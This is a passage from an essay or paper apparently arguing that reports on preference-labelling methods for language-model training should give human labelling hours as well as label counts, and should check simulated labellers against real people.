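An accurate summary would be "ten times fewer labels and, under these assumptions, 1.3 to 10 times fewer hours". It should also give the point at which selection stops saving time, which here is when the relative time multiplied by the number of labellers reaches 10.

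Anyone with access to the pairs can narrow the range by counting words. For example, random pairs might average 300 words, including their prompts, and selected pairs 450. At 240 words a minute, a labeller would read a random pair in 75 seconds and a selected pair in about 112. This suggests a relative time of about 1.5, unless labellers skim or have to check facts. If labellers are likely to disagree more on the selected pairs, the noise correction can replace the guess about extra labellers.

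The same method shows that a smaller saving in labels can shrink or disappear when measured in hours. ADPO saved 1.5- to 1.9-fold in labels, depending on the target, and people would label only the pairs that were hard for the model to separate. If those pairs took 1.5 times as long as the average pair, the saving in hours would range from none to 1.3-fold.

### Objections to measuring hours

Labelling times from one task may not apply to another. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, workers took about 6 minutes per question, whether they were marking errors or giving preferences. Christiano and colleagues' labellers needed only a few seconds per comparison. Layout also affects labelling time. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of how people evaluate machine translation, showing the outputs of two translation models side by side reduced the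 average time, but showing three or four didn't reduce it further.

Labeling times depend on the interface and the length of the texts, so it is a good idea to publish the text lengths and a description of the interface along with the times. Other projects can then adjust the times to their own conditions. Label counts also depend on the conditions in which they were measured. The ratio between two methods' times on the same task is probably more useful to other projects than the times themselves, but a new project should still run its own pilot.

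Companies that don't want to reveal how many people they employ or what they pay can instead publish relative hours, such as "40% of the baseline's hours", or output per shift. In *ARM* (2026), a study of robot training, five labellers compared two ways of marking progress in recordings. They completed 250 samples in an eight-hour shift with the new method and 100 with the old. That is 1.9 minutes per sample instead of 4.8, though both figures would be lower if the shift included breaks.

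Simulation lets researchers repeat an experiment with the same labeller, change one thing at a time, and collect 200,000 choices without paying anyone. But some studies use only ideal labels. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also relied on them, using a labeller that always picks the option with the higher true reward. The researchers did run a test with real crowd labels, and they suggest that the crowd's mixed preferences may have been hard for their algorithms to capture.

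In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to chat with four models and judge them, then had GPT-4o simulate each person in the same experiment. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but it predicted individual judgments much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. It also exaggerated how much an answer's position on the screen affected judgments.

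These results support using simulation to decide which training methods to test with people. They give less support to simulated results for methods that select pairs, because those methods depend on individual judgments. Newer models may predict people's choices better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but better predictions still wouldn't show how long people take to choose.

Simulated labellers also don't rush or lose interest. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested methods that learn a user's style from edits to summaries. In the simulation, both methods beat a version without personalisation after one edit. With people, only one method improved between the first and last summary, and its users seemed to have resorted to deleting sentences, possibly because they were tired.

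The human groups had only 8 to 13 members, so the difference in results is weak evidence. The loss of participants is clearer. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished. They excluded 18 for finishing in under five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left 30. A label budget based on the simulation would have left out all of this lost work.

Checking a simulator against people can be cheap. In *PanicToCalm* (2025), a project on counselling during panic attacks, three experts judged 50 pairs, and their majority choice matched the simulator's on 88% of them. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 76% to 94%. Larger tests are affordable too. Kirk and colleagues' participants spent an average of 52 minutes each at £12 an hour, for a total of about 460 hours and £5,500 before fees. A developer that plans to collect 20,000 labels could easily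 justify a test of that size.

A report should keep the chart of labels because label counts are easier to reproduce than times, which vary with the people, the software and the rule for breaks. But a count is reproducible only if the paper defines a label and describes the method fully. Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results, and their prompts come from an internal collection. Publishing anonymous time logs would let other researchers apply their own rules for breaks and check the averages.

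AI models now give many of the labels that people used to give, which reduces the total human time, but the remaining human work still affects the result. Liu and colleagues gave their AI labellers nearly the same guidelines as their human ones, along with up to eight human-labelled examples for each new pair. An error in one of those examples can influence many AI labels. A report on AI labelling should list the human hours spent on examples, guidelines and checks separately from the computing bill. If the study reuses a reward model or simulator trained on human choices, the report should also give the human hours spent producing that data or state that they are unknown.
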